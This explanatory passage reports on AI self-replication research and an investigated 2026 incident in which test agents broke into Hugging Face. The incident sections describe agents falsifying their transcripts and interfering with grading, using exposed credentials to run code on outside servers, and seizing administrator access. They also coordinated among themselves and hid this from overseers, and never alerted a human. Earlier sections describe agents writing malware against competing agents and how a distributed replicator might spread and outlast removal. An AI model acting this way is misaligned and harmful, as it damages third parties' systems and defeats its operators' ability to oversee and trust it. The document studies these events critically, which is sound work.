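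Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, reports on a June 2026 preprint for which researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and ServiceNow built a prototype worm that uses open-weight models. The worm runs its model on the graphics chips of the computers it infects and uses the model to work out how to infect others. Each suitable host supplies the electricity and computing power for the next infection. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, calls the worm "self-sustaining", but it still needed hosts with powerful enough chips.

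The researchers ran the worm on an isolated virtual network and have restricted access to its code. An ordinary worm carries attacks that its author prepared for particular kinds of machine. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech article, this one chooses its method to suit each machine it encounters. Fixing one weakness would stop an ordinary worm that relied on it, but this one might then look for another.

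People had asked for replication in all these attacks, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a test in which nobody did. Several agents were each assigned to convert the same Python system into a different programming language, and none knew about the others. When they noticed that something was interfering with their work, within four hours they wrote self-replicating malware to attack the competing agents. They also ended one another's processes and disabled user accounts. The malware copied itself, not the agents' weights or scaffolds. The test is still relevant because an ordinary coding job led the agents to write a replicating program, whereas most other studies examine only whether agents can replicate when told to.

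### Anthropic's fifteen television boxes

Expensive graphics chips are scarce, and their owners usually watch them. Zhou and Freeman therefore asked whether a replicator could run on cheap household devices, and published their results on 12 October 2026. The previous month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that within a year AI might take over "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet, a network of infected devices under common control.

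Zhou and Freeman tested separate parts of the problem:

- They asked a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, to set up the software for running a model on nine kinds of hardware. It succeeded on eight.
- They divided a 26-billion-parameter model, Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, among 15 off-brand Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second.
- They put an agent on a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, and tested whether it could spread to all of them. The agent running on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four trials out of five, and seven in the other.

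The machines in the spreading test could be entered without a login, so Zhou and Freeman describe the result as an upper limit on real-world success. A more serious limitation is that GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, was too large for the imitation devices and had to run on a separate server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. On each device it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about one per cent as many parameters.

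GLM-5.2 therefore spread a different model and never copied itself. The experiment also depended on a central server running GLM-5.2, and switching it off would have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman say a real replicator would have no such central point. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it, even though the smaller ones could ask a larger model for help.

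Centrum.cz reports that when Qwen3.5-9B passed its notes from one generation to the next, its success rate at setting up the software rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent. Copies can therefore benefit from their predecessors' failures without any change to the model's weights. The inherited notes improved a skill, but there was no sign in the test that they changed the agent's goal.

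Several critics thought Anthropic had claimed too much. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, saw "no self-replication, no hacking and no agency" in the experiments, only a set-up designed to succeed. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He added that running a small model on cheap televisions did not amount to a security crisis.

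Kurtzer is right that the small models did not replicate themselves. But Zhou and Freeman were asking how far existing models are from self-replication, and testing the parts separately is a reasonable way to find out. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Geo News that a worm able to improvise and spread without a central service might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility was worth considering but warned against treating it as a forecast, because nobody knows how likely it is.

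### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman describe a gap between the smallest model that can complete the sequence, which currently has 744 billion parameters, and the largest models that the target devices can run, which have up to about 30 billion. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect one to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small replicators may be possible soon afterwards.

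They call this a rough estimate, and it covers less than the headlines suggested. According to Tom's Hardware, they based it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability. A small model could match GLM-5.2's score and still be worse at long sequences of commands, which is where small models now fail. Even a small model that handled those sequences as well as GLM-5.2 would only have reached the standard of a test with no login. They also don't predict that the boxes will get any faster.

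In another respect the forecast is late, because Palisade's Qwen3.6-27B, also below 30 billion parameters, had already copied itself to another machine in May. It ran on a data-centre chip, and the vulnerable machines in Palisade's test were servers, not unfamiliar household devices. So a small model can already replicate on good hardware, at least in a laboratory, but the forecast concerns whether one can do so on hardware that almost nobody guards.

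### Size and speed

The size of a model's file is its number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes up. Developers often compress weights to 4 bits each, with some loss of quality. At 8 bits to the byte, Gemma4-26B-A4B then needs

26 billion × 4 / 8 = 13 billion bytes, or 13 GB.

The television boxes have between 1 and 4 GB of memory, so none could hold the whole model. The model takes up a little under 0.9 GB on each box when it is spread over 15 of them. The time needed to send a model to a new host depends on the model's size and the connection speed.

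| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits | Time to send at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 6 minutes |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 26 billion | 13 GB | 17 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 61 GB | 1.4 hours |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 8.3 hours |

At 8 bits per parameter, the files are twice as large. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model would be roughly 119 GB and take about 2.6 hours to transfer. Many home connections upload much more slowly than they download. At 10 megabits a second, even Gemma would take nearly three hours.

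Size is less of an obstacle than sceptics sometimes suggest, at least for the smaller models, since a 13 GB download is smaller than many video games. Tom's Hardware raises a stronger objection, that a model divided among many devices has to pass data between them constantly while it runs. Much of that traffic might stay inside one home or office if the devices were together, but few homes have 15 television boxes. Devices in separate households would have to exchange the data over the internet, where the traffic would be slower and easier to notice.

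Speed is a bigger obstacle. At 0.39 tokens a second, an agent needs about 7 hours to produce 10,000 tokens, a modest amount of reasoning for a technical job. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that, at the boxes' speed, setting up the software on one new host would take Qwen3.5-9B 28 to 51 hours and Gemma 71 to 150 hours (roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens at 0.39 tokens a second). A conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes because it runs fixed instructions and doesn't need to generate a plan for each machine.

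A replicator might combine the two methods, using ordinary code for routine steps and calling its model only when something unexpected happened. It would then use far fewer tokens on each new host. Tom's Hardware considers this kind of hybrid a real concern.

Large numbers of infected devices would not provide much computing power either. The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices, most of them Android television boxes. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a network of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma, at 15 boxes per copy. Together, the copies would do about as much work as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which fit into five ordinary data-centre servers. A replicator of this kind could spread very widely and still be able to do little else.

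### When copies outnumber removals

Slowness alone does not prevent a replicator from spreading. What matters is whether it makes copies faster than people remove them. Suppose each copy makes b new copies a day on average, and people remove existing copies at a rate of d a day. If the population is N(0) at the start, then after t days it will on average be

N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − d)t)

The number of copies grows only if the copying rate b is greater than the removal rate d, and it then doubles every ln 2/(b − d) days. With b = 0.5 and d = 0.3 per day, the doubling time is 0.693/0.2, or about 3.5 days. Each copy makes an average of b/d = 1.67 new ones before somebody removes it. Ulrich proposed limiting this average.

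The rate b is how often a copy tries multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. At Palisade's 33 per cent, a copy that tries three times every two days has a b of about 0.5. A seemingly low success rate can therefore be enough if failed attempts have no consequences for the program. The monitoring O'Reilly describes would lower b by blocking more attempts, and would raise the removal rate because copies would be removed sooner after a failed attempt.

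An average hides the bad luck that a single copy may have. Let q be the probability that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The next thing to happen to the copy is either removal, with probability d/(b + d), or the making of another copy, with probability b/(b + d). After a copying there are two lines, and both have to die out, so

q = d/(b + d) + b/(b + d) × q²

When b is greater than d, the relevant solution is q = d/b, which in the example is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Most lines started by a single escaped copy would therefore die out, even though the program can spread. But if ten copies escape independently, the chance that all ten lines die out is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A few early failures would be poor evidence about the danger from repeated escapes.

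Copies of a self-replicating program share the work of spreading, so the total amount of work is a misleading guide to how long spreading takes. Tom's Hardware correctly calculates that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take one agent about 6,300 years. But if the number of copies doubles every 3.5 days, one copy becomes 133,000 after about 17 doublings, or roughly two months.

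Growth at that rate could not last, because suitable hosts would run out. If copies can spread only to uninfected devices, b falls as those devices become scarcer. The population levels off when a fraction 1 − d/b of the suitable hosts is infected, where b is the starting value. In the example, that is 40 per cent. The population could stay near that level indefinitely, as some diseases do, with new infections replacing the copies that people remove.

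### Can anyone switch off a spread-out replicator?

Nobody can end a replicator with one command if it has no central server. Computers infected with PlugX reported to a single address, which was its weak point, but a replicator that ran its own model would not need one. Zhou and Freeman want people to secure their devices against such programs, but also to plan for replicators that are "here to stay", as Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes them.

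Even without an off switch, defenders do not have to find every copy. The population will shrink as long as they remove copies faster than the program makes new ones.

Figures from Mirai, a botnet of household devices that appeared in 2016, give an idea of what is possible. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that when an internet provider quarantined infected customers, 92 per cent of the infections were gone within 14 days. Without any notification, 74 per cent were. If removal happens at a constant rate, these figures correspond to

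d = −ln(0.08)/14 = 0.18 a day with quarantine, and
d = −ln(0.26)/14 = 0.10 a day without it.

A replicator that makes 0.15 copies a day, or about one a week, would grow in number at the lower removal rate and die out at the higher one. Quarantine would do little against a replicator that makes 0.5 copies a day unless it also stopped infected devices from reaching new hosts.

Mirai may have been unusually easy to remove because it stayed only in a device's working memory. Unplugging the device removed it until the device was infected again. A replicator that saved itself to storage would last longer.

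However, a model divided among many boxes stops working if it loses a box that holds the only copy of one part. If boxes disappeared at the lower of Mirai's two rates, a group of 15 would lose one about every 17 hours, and the chance that all 15 would last the 71 hours that Gemma needs for its fastest set-up would be only about 1 per cent. The replicator would have to keep spare copies of every part of the model and continually replace lost boxes. Each copy would then need more devices and create more traffic, both of which would make the replicator easier to find.

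Besides a replicator on household devices, Zhou and Freeman consider a powerful hacking model that breaks into data centres quickly and a model that cheats people out of computing credits. People would have different ways of stopping each one. The television boxes are poor hosts, but hardly anyone monitors them. A replicator in data centres would have fast hardware, but the companies that own the hardware would have security staff and a strong interest in removing the replicator. One that paid for its computing would need accounts, which cloud companies can close.

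Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. That is fair for the boxes at least, because Kimwolf infected two million devices without a language model. Centrum.cz reports that some of them left the factory with the same unprotected entry point that Zhou and Freeman's test relied on. Closing it would protect owners from both ordinary botnets and any future replicator, without anyone first having to decide whether the intruding program had a goal of its own. Boxes already in people's homes are harder to fix, and many may remain available as hosts until their owners throw them away.

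## Have real incidents shown AI agents leaving their mission?

In most experiments on replication and shutdown, researchers told the agents what to do or arranged the situation they faced. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into computers that nobody had asked them to touch, including some belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and gave three outside investigators access, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

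### Tasks with no solution

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each one received a program with a known security flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The instructions allowed no other method. The agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments that should have isolated them from each other and from the internet, but they could all install software from the same internal store. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the break-in ran on an internal research model trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

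Some of the flaws offered no way to reach the flag. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the shared store, where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

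Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. Although OpenAI was not running this check, the agents spent the next few days trying to evade it by replacing the programs they had to attack with easier ones, falsifying their transcripts and interfering with the grading.

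### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents were looking there for records of other attempts at the test, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working login details exposed on the internet. The next day agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 eventually took part. OpenAI says they ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

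Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
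| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them, the main reason was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. None of the categories concerns staying in operation. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully, but people at Hugging Face formed a similar impression. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

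The agents generally understood that they were outside their assignment. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another refused to join because the activity was malicious. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, which it regarded as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). But such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." No agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering it.

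Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them, but do not know which. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Some of these agents noticed they had lost access and decided to wait, and one posted on the board that its route no longer worked. OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the break-in until 20 July, and then stopped the tests. By 23 July it had shut down the family of research models and locked away their weights.

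### What outlasted the agents

As Wijk and colleagues describe it, the attack did not involve self-replication. OpenAI itself had started all of the tens of thousands of agents. The agents copied notes, tools and stolen login details, but the investigators do not describe them copying their own weights.

Their work nevertheless continued after individual agents had stopped. The agent that founded the board met a newer one that had the same task and was allowed to use much more computing power. It sent the newer agent its notes, reasoning that the other agent could take over the research. The newer agent became one of the main coordinators and sent out hundreds of assignments. Before finishing, other agents left scripts that would later report to the board on how the scorer behaved.

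OpenAI also describes earlier and later episodes in which agents acted on its systems without permission:

| Date in 2026 | Assigned work | What the agents did | What they left or reused | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Training tasks that needed files they could not reach | Exchanged notes and reached the internet | Notes that later agents found | A team noticed some of it in late May, but no shutdown followed |
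| 26 June to 5 July | ExploitGym | Took administrator control of the software store | A lasting user account | The store failed under the load, and OpenAI took it offline |
| 8 to 13 July | ExploitGym | Broke into Hugging Face | Notes, tools and keys | Most agents stopped on 12 July, and Hugging Face shut out the rest |
| 19 July | A cybersecurity test | Took control of part of OpenAI's research network | A key from the earlier activity | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests the next day |

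OpenAI erased the first message board on 6 July, and agents built a new one two days later. The company thinks the research model had become more likely to try this because agents had learned during its training to use improvised channels. The agents that acted on 19 July ran on a different internal model. They found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access, which did not require any agent to keep running from one episode to the next.

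To clean up, OpenAI therefore had to stop the agents, disable 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and remove 22 administrator accounts they had created. PlugX, which survived on flash drives, posed a similar clean-up problem on a larger scale.

Other companies have had related incidents. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's agents have escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, and cite a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing.

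### Willing to stop

Many agents took actions that could end their own runs, which they should have avoided if they had replaced their task with survival. Some experiments on the board required an agent to risk crashing itself or losing the program it had to attack. Coordinators looked for volunteers, often agents with little budget left. One volunteer had to accept "permadeath" and went ahead. Another tried to trigger a reset and never returned, and the others then warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

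Many volunteers expected the imaginary scorer to fail them whatever they did next, because they had already seen a flag obtained by the forbidden method. These sacrifices are evidence against survival as a goal in itself, but they are compatible with survival as a means of completing the task, since it no longer serves that purpose once the task is lost.

Some agents hesitated. One that had promised to take part tried to delay by two hours and wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget. Another agent argued that its own chance of passing was already gone and that the result could help hundreds of others. The first agent then decided to keep its promise, although the investigators could not confirm that it carried out the experiment. Its hesitation could be a trace of self-preservation, an imitation of how a person would agonise over such a choice, or reluctance to give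 up a last chance at the task.

An agent with better prospects weighed the trade-off more explicitly. It had planned to use the end of its run to try a way of interfering with the grading, but dropped the plan shortly before submitting its answer. It estimated that the attempt had perhaps a 20 per cent chance of ruining its own result, and that the method would help only if the calculated flag failed, which it thought less than 5 per cent likely. Both estimates were about passing the test. The agent submitted its answer even though it expected that doing so would end its run.

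Agents treated their memories in the same practical way, protecting them or being willing to lose them depending on what seemed to help with the test. Some resets of the computers they ran on erased recent work, so agents saved notes on the board. But agents that wanted to hide how they had obtained the flag considered causing a reset to erase part of the transcript. The reset would also have returned their own memories to an earlier state.

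### Forbidden means, or a different goal?

Of the four ways of leaving a mission, the use of forbidden means best fits these events. The agents kept working on the test, and OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluation. The agents were not orphaned, because OpenAI could still end their runs, although it did not yet know that it needed to.

In a shorter summary, OpenAI calls the same actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The two descriptions are compatible if "solving the evaluation" means getting a passing score. An agent can pursue that score by stealing or falsifying an answer, but OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could exploit a particular flaw, which such an answer would not show.

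Evidence suggests that the models learned this before July. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine to change the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI's later review found that cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task both became more common over the training runs behind the research model.

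This looks like goal misgeneralisation. Just as the CoinRun agent learned to go right, these models may have learned to get a passing result any way they could. The match is imperfect because training sometimes rewarded the bad behaviour directly. But in both cases, the problem existed before the agent began the task in which people noticed it.

Evidence that the goal changed during the July runs is weaker. OpenAI found that agents turned to more forbidden methods as they worked longer, and that those allowed to reason more were more likely to join the board. This could be goal drift, but an agent that works longer also has more time to exhaust the permitted methods and come across the board.

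The agents' loyalty to one another looks more like a new goal. Many agents shared discoveries that could not help with their own tasks, and the investigators did not notice any trying to benefit from the board without contributing. One agent reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." OpenAI had not asked these agents to work together, but it had trained its models to divide work among helpers when they had a tool for doing so. It believes this habit spread to situations without the tool.

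The agents ended up with an aim that no operator had set for these runs, and some put it ahead of their own results. That fits part of the original claim, but not the part about self-preservation, because the aim led agents to end their runs. It also isn't clear whether helping the board was a goal in itself. Most of the board's projects looked for a general way to pass the test, so an agent could help its peers in the hope of benefiting later. But an agent whose experiment would end its own run couldn't benefit later, and it may have been following a habit of cooperation without pursuing any new goal.

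In its own follow-up evaluation, OpenAI found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and scaffold. If that result holds up, the behaviour depends heavily on the setting, as resistance to shutdown does in many experiments.

### Autonomy without a survival goal

Some people find the incident alarming because it shows that a program can escape its operator's control without having survival as a goal. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls it "a major warning shot" in a post republished from Planned Obsolescence, and adds that it might be the last one. A reader of the post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. Both can be right, because the reader's comment is about the agents'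 goals, and a system that tries too hard can still do serious damage.

The agents organised themselves in ways OpenAI had not designed. They set up mailboxes, assigned work and introduced rules for pausing or vetoing actions. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. They did not always follow their own rules. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. Even so, Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

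In Witten's terms, the agents had a good deal of self-government. Like Lenat's program AM, they chose their own subgoals but not the final goal that led to most of this work. They had much less of Witten's other kind of autonomy, the ability to maintain themselves, because they still ran on OpenAI's computers. They came closer to it on 19 July, when agents gained administrator control over part of the network on which OpenAI ran them. That kind of access could help an agent resist being switched off, but OpenAI was still able to stop the tests the next day.

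Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In late May, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the software store in the same way, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the store failed in July, OpenAI repaired the weakness it had found and restarted the tests within two days. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Some of the agents' apparent autonomy therefore came from people not stopping them when they could have, and the agents' hiding does not fully explain the delay.

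### What the transcripts leave open

The agents wrote openly about cheating, which makes their reasoning more useful as evidence. They tried to falsify the record of their actions but not their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not read it. Wijk and colleagues searched for attempts to manipulate the reasoning and found none. Even so, a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its behaviour.

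The transcripts were also difficult to review because most were very long, often millions of tokens. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. At least 96 transcripts also contained falsified records of commands, although all the examples the investigators found were small tests.

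Another limit is that the investigators mainly studied transcripts from agents that had used the board, so their figures are weak evidence about the motives of the many thousands that never found it. OpenAI restricted the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July and could remove confidential material from the report. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

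The incident also doesn't show whether the main coordinators would have resisted shutdown, because they stopped without any sign that they knew it was coming. Researchers could learn more by rerunning the agents with tasks that all have solutions, or by warning some of them that an operator was about to end their runs. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations into the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them. The most direct experiments on this incident would need the research model itself, but OpenAI told the investigators that it had encrypted the model and that even its own researchers could no longer use it.
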